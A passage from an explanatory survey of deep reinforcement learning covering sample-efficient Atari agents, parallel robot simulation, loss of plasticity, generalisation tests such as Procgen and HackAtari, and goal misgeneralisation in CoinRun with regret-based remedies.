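| BBF (2023) | 225% | 92% | 105% | 12 |
| EASimulus (January 2026) | 182% | 77% | 100% | 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent (August 2026) | 180% | 105% | 107% | 14 |

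The interquartile mean for EfficientZero comes from *MINT* (2026), and those for BBF and the last row come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Progress on this measure has nearly stopped. Chen and colleagues' method scores about two and a half points higher than BBF, and that gap changes by a point if BBF's score is taken from *MINT* instead, which reports 103% from 50 runs per game.

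In *From Observations to Events* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues present EASimulus, which trains its policy inside a learned model that also predicts which parts of the screen are about to change. They describe it as the first model-based agent with a superhuman interquartile mean, but their comparison leaves out agents that search ahead, such as EfficientZero, which had already reached 102%. Such records are also uncertain. *Simulus* reported an interquartile mean of 99% for the agent that EASimulus builds on, but Peng, Li and colleagues got 91% when they re-ran that agent with the recommended settings. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names EfficientZero V2 as the best search-based agent on the benchmark.

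"Human-level in two hours" is therefore true of the average score, but the agents still do worse than the human on many games. BBF beats the human on fewer than half of them. EASimulus scores 100 on Private Eye, where random play scores 25 and the human 69,571. When each game's human-normalized score is capped at 100%, BBF averages about 66%, whereas Agent57 reached 100% over its 57 games.

BBF's performance does seem to carry over to Atari games outside the 26-game benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues ran it on the 29 other games, randomly repeating the previous action to make the games less predictable. These games are harder for both BBF and DQN, but BBF still roughly matched a DQN that had 500 times as much data, as it did on the original 26.

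### Paying in computation

Learning from less play takes more computation. An Atari emulator running at 6,000 frames a second gets through two hours of play in just over a minute, but BBF needs about ten hours to train on that much play, using half of a high-end graphics chip. EfficientZero trains in 8.5 hours but occupies four graphics chips and 512 processor cores. These methods are a poor choice for someone who only wants a good Atari player, but they make sense as practice for settings where experience is slow or dangerous to collect.

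Further computation brings diminishing returns. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF together and used their average Q-values to choose actions and compute targets. Averaging five estimates with independent errors cuts the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45% of its size, which makes the targets stable enough that no target network is needed. At a replay ratio of 2, the interquartile mean rose from 84% to 96%, for about eight times the computation. Putting a similar number of weights into one wide network instead lowered the interquartile mean to 72% and took 14 times the computation.

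So the structure matters more than the size, but the gain is modest. The group of five beat a single BBF on 15 of 26 games, with five runs per game. Its 96% is below the 103 to 105% that other researchers report for a single BBF at a replay ratio of 8. That higher ratio takes only four times as many gradient steps. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their method to gain from a higher ratio too, but did not have the computing power to test it.

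### Do small-budget rankings hold at 200 million frames?

Much of the work on Atari 100K has assumed that the strongest agents at 200 million frames are also the ones to beat at 400,000. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, tested this by running seven older algorithms at both budgets. These are the human-normalised scores after 100,000 decisions:

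| Algorithm | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% |
| Prioritised replay | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% |
| Dueling network | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| Distributional DQN | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |

QR-DQN and IQN extend distributional DQN by representing the range of possible returns more flexibly. Such methods do better than the simple dueling network at 200 million frames. But at 100,000 decisions, IQN is close to plain DQN on the median and well behind the dueling network on both measures.

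Korkmaz concludes that studies in a whole line of research used the wrong baselines. One example is DrQ, which trains a dueling network on randomly shifted copies of the screen. Its reported score was 82% above that of DER, the small-data version of Rainbow, but Korkmaz finds a gain of only 11% over the plain dueling network. A later reproduction of DrQ with more seeds scored below the plain dueling network.

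There is good evidence that the algorithms' rankings change with the amount of experience, but weaker evidence that the dueling network is the best baseline when experience is limited. It leads clearly on the median, and at the 20th percentile of the games it scores 7.6%, against 3.4% for Double DQN, the next best. But its mean score is slightly below those of Double DQN and distributional DQN. Korkmaz also gave all the algorithms DrQ's settings, which may favor the dueling network because DrQ's designers chose them for an agent that had one.

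There is a theoretical reason to expect reversals. For a simplified setting with linear estimators, Korkmaz uses a known result on regret, the total return an agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants and the length of the episodes, it grows as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,I\,K$$

where d is the number of weights and I is the error that remains even with perfect training, because the estimator is too simple. Take a small model with d = 25 and I = 0.01, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.0001. After 10,000 episodes, the small model's regret is 3,000 and the large model's about 10,000. After 25 million, the small model's is 1.4 million and the large model's 0.5 million. A large model pays more at the start to learn its many weights, and a small one pays forever for what it cannot represent.

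Newer agents show the same pattern. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF and two of its predecessors for a million decisions instead of 100,000. One predecessor's lead over the other disappeared by the end, although BBF stayed ahead of both. The choice of games may add a further bias, since Korkmaz writes that Kaiser and colleagues picked the 26 games on which their own agent or Rainbow had done well.

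### Making experience cheap

Robotics researchers made simulated steps much faster, rather than developing methods that learn more from each step. Older systems simulated each robot on a processor core and sent the results to a graphics chip for training. Newer simulators compute the physics of thousands of robots on the same graphics chip that trains the neural network.

Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal with PPO in this way on a single workstation. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about 20 minutes for rough ground, and the policies worked on the real robot. Two years earlier, Hwangbo and colleagues needed up to eleven hours per training run.

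Training such a policy takes a great deal of experience. The PPO settings in *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) are typical. The simulator runs 8,192 robots for 24 steps of 0.02 seconds each, which makes 196,608 steps per round, or 65 minutes of robot time. After 800 rounds the policy has trained on 157 million steps, or 36 days of robot time. PPO uses each step five times before discarding it.

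Wasting data matters little in simulation, so PPO became the standard algorithm for training robots there. However, each robot contributes only about half a second of movement per round, so later rewards affect the policy only through the critic's estimates.

Parallel simulation doesn't help with tasks that lack a fast simulator, and a real robot gathers experience only in real time. Wang and colleagues mention a controller for reorienting objects by vision that needed nearly 100 million interactions, and note that some household tasks are hard to simulate at all.

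### Off-policy rivals to PPO

Even in simulation, computing the physics can become the slowest part of training, for example on uneven ground. An off-policy algorithm can then keep training on stored steps while the simulator runs. Seo and colleagues adapted two such algorithms, SAC and TD3, to thousands of robots simulated in parallel, and called the new versions FastSAC and FastTD3. The two differ mainly in how they explore. SAC's objective includes a bonus for random actions, while TD3 adds noise from a fixed range to its actions.

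FastSAC and FastTD3 trained two humanoids, a Unitree G1 and a Booster T1, to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090. PPO learned more slowly in wall-clock time and struggled when the simulator pushed the robot every one to three seconds. On longer movements copied from people, FastSAC and FastTD3 did as well as PPO or better.

Several adjustments made this work. Ordinary SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to counter overestimation. Seo and colleagues got better results by averaging the estimates, as earlier work had found for critics with layer normalisation. They also trained on batches of up to 8,000 steps and set the range of each action from the limits of the robot's joints.

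Sabatini and colleagues at ETH Zurich studied why standard SAC fails in this setting. One cause is that it treats an episode that ran out of time as one that really ended, an error also present in OpenAI's PPO program. If a robot is walking steadily and earning 1 per step at γ = 0.97, its state is worth about 33 (1/0.03), but the error sets the target on the last step to 1. PPO can correct this with its current value estimate because it uses the data immediately. SAC may use the same step many rounds later, when that estimate is out of date, so the ETH version stores the last observation before the reset and re-evaluates it each time it uses the step.

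The other changes were narrower action limits, much smaller random movements at the start of training, and value targets that included five steps of observed rewards. With these changes, SAC matched PPO's reward on five four-legged robots and exceeded it on two humanoids, using the reward functions that engineers had written for PPO.

However, SAC took more wall-clock time than PPO, the opposite of what Seo and colleagues found. SAC takes 200 gradient steps per round where PPO takes 20, and it has larger networks and a lower learning rate. The two teams used different rewards, simulators and settings, so neither result shows which algorithm is faster in general. Sabatini and colleagues criticise the earlier work for rewriting the rewards for its tasks. They also report that SAC varied more between seeds than PPO, and that a high reward on the G1 did not always mean a natural gait.

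SAC did not save much experience here either. Its settings imply that it uses each step about eight times, compared with PPO's five, and it trained for the same number of rounds. Its main attraction is that, after simulation, a robot could continue training with the same algorithm on its own stored experience, which PPO cannot do efficiently. Sabatini and colleagues leave that for future work, but they cite earlier experiments by Smith and colleagues, in which off-policy learning taught a real robot to walk within minutes without parallel copies.

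### Why training harder on the same data can backfire

Reusing data more often does not always improve results. Chen and colleagues tried replay ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four Atari games. Performance was best at moderate ratios such as 4 on Alien and Amidar and at low ratios on Breakout. It kept improving as the ratio rose only on Bank Heist.

One reason it is hard to use less experience is primacy bias, the tendency of a network to overfit its earliest experience and then learn poorly from what comes later. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) reports an extreme test in which a SAC agent trained intensively on its first 100 transitions and then continued normally. Its network still could not learn after the agent had collected hundreds of thousands more transitions.

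Their remedy is to periodically replace the weights in the network's last layers with random ones while keeping the replay memory. Performance drops at each reset, but the new layers can relearn quickly from everything the agent has stored, without the bias towards the earliest data. D'Oro and colleagues later extended the resets to the convolutional layers, moving their weights 20% of the way towards random values, and could then raise the replay ratio to 16 without losing performance. BBF moves these weights 50% of the way and, at a replay ratio of 8, resets about once every five and a half minutes of play.

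Another symptom is the dormant neuron. Sokar and colleagues (2023) compare each hidden unit's average output with the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,|h_k|}$$

Here h is a unit's output, H is the number of units in the layer, and the averages run over many inputs. A unit whose score is at or near zero is dormant and contributes almost nothing. In value-based agents such as DQN, the share of dormant units grows during training, so the network loses capacity. The paper's method, ReDo, gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The units can then start learning again, while the network's output barely changes. This disrupts the network less than resetting whole layers.

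Chen and colleagues found another sign of this problem, which is that at high replay ratios a few weights in the layers after the convolutions grow much larger than the rest. Their agent measures this imbalance and resets weights when the imbalance becomes too large. The resets clearly helped on Alien but made little difference on the other three games, perhaps because resetting weights also erases useful learning.

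They also describe a problem that heavy replay makes worse. Consecutive screens look almost alike, so when firing earns a point on one screen, training also raises the value of firing on the next. Firing then looks like the best action there too, so the target for the first screen rises again. If the agent replays this transition often enough, the value climbs towards 100, the return for earning a point at every step, even if no further points follow. Restricting the choice of action in the targets for rewarded steps helped on Alien, where rewards are frequent, but made little difference or was slightly harmful on the other three games.

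### When PPO stops learning

PPO can also have these problems, even though it trains on fresh data. Its data change as the policy changes, and a network that has adapted to one situation may adapt badly to the next. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained PPO to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and changed the friction between its feet and the floor from time to time. A learner that kept its ability to adapt would recover after each change, but PPO with its standard settings walked well at first and then got worse and worse. The same loss of adaptability may explain why PPO's score on Ant collapsed in the 10-million-step runs by Tomar and colleagues, even though the friction in those runs stayed the same.

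Resetting whole layers is a poor remedy for PPO because PPO doesn't store old transitions that the new layers could relearn from. Dohare and colleagues instead used continual backpropagation, which reinitialises a very small fraction of the units, the least useful ones, throughout training. Combined with a penalty on large weights, this let PPO keep learning through the changes in friction. The weight penalty alone also helped a good deal.

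*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla et al., 2024) reports a related failure in PPO agents on Atari and MuJoCo. As training continued, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer varied along fewer independent directions, until the network could hardly distinguish different states. Running more epochs (passes over each batch) made this worse, so PPO cannot simply use more epochs to learn from less experience.

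The collapse also disables clipping, PPO's main safeguard against large policy changes. Suppose the network has come to represent two states almost identically, and an action is good in one and bad in the other. Any update that makes the action more likely in the first state also makes it more likely in the second. Clipping cannot separate the two states again, so the policy may change far more than the clip range suggests.

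Moalla and colleagues added a penalty on how much the hidden layer's outputs change during each round, similar to PPO's limit on changes in the action probabilities. The penalty kept the representation richer and reduced the collapses in performance.

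## Do trained agents cope when the game or task changes?

When the friction under Ant's feet changed, PPO could keep learning. A stricter test is to freeze the trained network, change something in the game and measure the score again. For years hardly anyone ran this test. Atari researchers trained and scored each agent on the same game, which is like testing an image classifier on its training images.

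### Sticky actions

The Atari emulator made the problem worse. The original console had no source of randomness, so each game starts in the same state and the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. A program can therefore score well by repeating one good sequence of moves, as HNeat did on Space Invaders. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tested how far this goes with the Brute, an algorithm that keeps a tree of every sequence it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for something better. In earlier work, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

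Their remedy was sticky actions. At every frame there is a 25% chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. An agent that decides every four frames sees its new action take effect at once 75% of the time and one frame late 19% of the time. The action has no effect at all in only 0.4% of cases (0.25⁴). That is enough to ruin a memorised sequence but hardly disturbs a player who reacts to the screen. These are average scores after 50 million frames:

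| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 60% of its score on every game, while DQN lost at most 11%. This rules out the simplest suspicion about DQN, that it was only replaying a sequence of moves.

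Other ways of adding randomness work less well than sticky actions. DeepMind's 2015 tests began each game with a random number of idle moves, but the game is deterministic after that, and methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random move can send the player off the edge. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to stand still before it reaches the edge, and the previous move will probably have stopped repeating by then.

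Sticky actions became part of the Atari platform, and many later studies use them with a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. Machado and colleagues also asked researchers to tune hyperparameters on a few games and test on the others, because hyperparameters, like network weights, can overfit to a fixed set of 60 games.

However, sticky actions change only the timing, while the colours, layout and enemies stay as they were in training. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, called such fixes superficial because the agent still meets nearly identical states over and over.

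### Other modes of the same game

Many Atari cartridges held several versions of their game, such as ones with faster enemies or invisible targets. The designers made these versions to entertain people, so they are a fair test that AI researchers did not shape. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default version of four games and then ran the frozen policy on other versions. In the table below, the second column of scores comes from an agent trained with regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The third comes from DQN trained on the new version, also for 50 million frames, and the last from repeating the single best action throughout.

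| New version | Trained on default | Default, regularised | Trained on new version | Best single action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster traffic and buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Freeway, cars that change speed | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Hero, starting at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43 | 31 | 68 | 2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 754 | 193 |
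| Space Invaders, invisible aliens | 179 | 290 | 518 | 175 |

DQN failed most clearly in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. Walking up while avoiding the cars works in every version, but DQN scored 31 on the default version and almost nothing once the traffic was faster, less than an agent gets by repeating one action. In Hero, the agent could reach level 3 or 4 from the usual start, but it did badly when the game began at level 5, which adds few new mechanics. DQN transferred best in Breakout, scoring 43 points on a changed version against 73 on the default.

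Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agent on the new versions throughout its training. On two of the three, its score rose and then fell while its score on the default version kept rising, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The regularisation combined a penalty on large weights with dropout, which switches off random units during training. It helped on Freeway and Space Invaders but hurt on Breakout. On the default games, it lowered the score from 73 to 34 on Breakout and from 9,034 to 6,506 on Hero. Training directly on the new version was still better in most cases.

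Agents can do better if they keep training on the changed game. After another 50 million frames on the faster Freeway, the regularised agent scored 25.4, while a new network trained there for all 100 million frames scored 7.5. On Hero, the regularised agent reached 4,105 after the extra 50 million frames and the unregularised one reached 497. A network that started from random weights scored 1,425 in the same number of frames. So what DQN learns on one version of a game can help or hinder its learning on another, depending on how it was trained.

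### How many levels does an agent need?

A few versions of four games cannot show how much variety is enough, so researchers need games that generate their own levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. The game generates each level from a number, so the team could train PPO on 100 levels or on millions and keep others for testing. They trained for 256 million steps with two networks, the small one from DeepMind's 2015 DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA, a DeepMind actor-critic system. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

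| Training levels | DQN's network, known levels | DQN's network, new levels | IMPALA's network, known levels | IMPALA's network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the agent solved nearly all of them but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network did no better with 100 levels. It pulled ahead only with more, and by 4,000 it did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. Other tasks need far more variety. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 mazes.

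The Procgen benchmark, which Cobbe and colleagues released in 2019, extends the idea to 16 games with generated levels. PPO overfitted to small training sets in almost all of them, and in some games it needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Rainbow beat PPO on several games but was much less consistent, doing poorly on others for reasons the team could not identify.

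One of the Procgen experiments bears directly on Atari. The team trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode, roughly as in an Atari game. The agents became competent on the first several levels, and their scores looked like real progress. When the team then put the levels in random order, tests showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Atari games differ somewhat from this setup, but the experiment shows that training scores can rise while agents gain very little general skill.

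The gap between known and new levels can mislead too, since an agent that has learned nothing has no gap. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore measured what random play scores on the same levels. He trained PPO on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and tested it on 100 new ones. There are two ways to test a PPO policy: draw each action from its probabilities, or always take the most probable one. These are some of the scores on new levels:

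| Game | Random play | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| Fruitbot | −2.7 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| Miner | 1.2 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| CoinRun | 3.3 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

On Miner, the same network does five times better than random play or worse than random play, depending on whether it acts with some randomness or always takes its top action, a choice that many papers don't mention. Keshari suggests that without randomness the agent may repeat a failing move forever, though he did not isolate the cause. On Heist, by contrast, the agent does fail to generalise. With longer training, it scored 6.9 on its training levels, about twice what random play scores there, but its score on new levels did not change.

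Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects and found that 11 tested agents on new levels. All 11 sampled PPO-style agents' actions from the policy, but nine did not set this explicitly where the code runs the test. His main runs lasted only 8 million steps. Policies tend to become more deterministic with longer training, so sampling actions and always taking the most likely one should then give more similar results.

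### HackAtari and the lazy opponent

New Procgen levels come from the same generator as the old ones. Results from a bigger change can be harder to interpret, because a lower score may only mean that the new task is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making the games easier, or at least no harder, for a person. Their tool, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

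In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball. In the "lazy enemy" variation, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent's task is the same, and someone who watches the ball would barely notice the change, but DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15 (21 is a perfect score). The agents had been using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was going.

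Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a feature that goes along with the right answer in training but is not the reason for it. It is hard to detect. Maps of which pixels influence a Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, and only changing the game reveals the dependence.

The agents had trained on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames and with sticky actions. Here are some of their scores before and after a change:

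| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo, monkeys and coconuts removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
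| Star Gunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

When every car in Freeway was stopped, so that the chicken only had to walk up, PPO's score fell from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35.

The Kangaroo result should probably be interpreted differently from the Pong result. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey but also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues note that agents tend to punch monkeys instead of climbing. The agents had found an effective way to maximise the score that the game's designers did not intend, and removing the monkeys took away their source of points.

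The team also recruited about 130 non-expert players online. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, then played a variation for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games compared, and much better in 11. They did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variation, which adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the other deep agents lost more than that.

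This is strong evidence of brittleness, but the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations because most agents had scored lower on them and because they expected that people would not. Some of the other variations did little harm. For example, PPO scored 413 points in Breakout with all the bricks turned red, against 391 before.

IMPALA also did far better than the other agents. Its typical score across all 32 variations fell but stayed above the human reference. It is unclear why IMPALA did better, because it differs from the other agents in its learning rule, data collection and network. The agents could not relearn during the test, whereas people had 15 minutes to adjust to the new version and a lifetime of experience with balls and cars. The DQN results on Freeway suggest that some of these agents would recover with more training, though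 that would take millions of frames.

### Skilled play towards the wrong goal

The Pong agent plays badly after the change. Other agents keep their skill but use it to go to the wrong place, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, the best known of which uses CoinRun.

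Researchers trained a PPO agent on the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end next to a wall, then tested it with the coin placed at random. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. In training, getting the coin and going right had required the same behaviour, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals, and going right seems to be easier to learn. The reward function was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly on it when the coin moved. With a badly chosen reward, by contrast, an agent scores well while doing something its designers did not want.

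Levels are narrow, so an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident, which makes it easy to misjudge how much the agent ignores the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent collected the moved coin in 59% of the test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

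Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic's value estimates. These were high at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference, so the critic had learned to value the end wall instead of the coin. The team then made that wall permeable. An agent following its critic would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The actor had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin, which was moving right.

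Telling this apart from plain loss of skill takes a definition. The team compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. One is that some goal R produced it, and the other is that a fixed routine d with no particular goal did:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

η is the prior weight given to each goal or routine. Goal misgeneralisation means that the agent earns a low reward and its behaviour is better explained by a goal than by a fixed routine. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position was about 8 million times more probable under the goal explanation. A policy that got stuck after its starting point moved was about 20 times more probable under the routine explanation. These probabilities are infeasible to compute for a real game, so in CoinRun researchers have to judge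 by watching what the agent does.

Two other experiments show different kinds of confusion. An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

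### Which remedies work?

Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard ways to reduce the loss of skill on new levels, using CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels. Penalising large weights, dropout, normalising the activations within each batch, and data augmentation (here, covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles) all helped. Combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address the same weakness. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these, though those agents trained for twice as long.

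Larger networks also help. On Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of filters in IMPALA's network, and each increase sped up learning and raised scores on new levels. The small DQN network hardly learned on Procgen. Atari results obtained with that network may therefore understate how well these algorithms can handle changes to a game.

Another approach is to give the agent a list or map of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. In the HackAtari tests, this nearly removed the sensitivity to colour. A PPO agent given simple object masks scored 259 on Breakout and 256 after the paddle and ball turned red, whereas ordinary PPO fell from 391 to 4. But when the cars were stopped in Freeway, the same mask agent fell from 33 to 0. The best object-based agent, which uses decision trees, lost about 20% overall and less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Someone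 has to write the object detector for each game, and the mask agents had trained for only 40 million frames, so the comparison with pixels is rough.

Work from 2026 tries to make the network learn what to ignore. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) describes a policy that learns to drop unnecessary relations between parts of the state, and reports a significant improvement on new Procgen levels after training on 200 levels. *VIGOR* (2026) tests a model-based method on simulated control tasks with visual distractions that were absent from training. The method came first or close to first on every kind of distraction except moving video backgrounds. In both papers, what the agent sees changes but its goal stays the same.

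A larger network or a cleaner image is unlikely to fix the CoinRun agent, because nothing in its training levels separates the coin from the end of the level. Training on 100,000 levels of the same kind did not help either. However, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. In the maze, by contrast, the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual position until the possible positions covered quite a large area.

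But the designers must know in advance which two goals the agent might confuse. Training on randomly varied levels, as in domain randomization in robotics, only helps if levels that distinguish the two goals come up often enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 5 of every 1,000 mazes. The average return of a policy that always runs to the corner is then at most 0.005 below the optimum. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.005 of it, it may well stop at this policy.

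Their alternative is to choose the training levels by regret, which here means a policy π's shortfall from the best possible policy on a single level ℓ:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$$

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the regret is high. If the agent always ran to the corner, the adversary would choose only the five unusual mazes, where the regret can be as large as 1, and the agent would then have to learn to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. Such a policy therefore cannot lose much return by pursuing the wrong goal on those levels.

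Adversaries are imperfect in practice. In the team's grid-world experiments, agents trained with existing regret-based methods were more robust than those trained with random sampling. They still misgeneralised in some cases, though less often with the more advanced methods. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that the agent can train on them. If the simulator always puts the cheese in the corner, the adversary cannot find levels where it is elsewhere.
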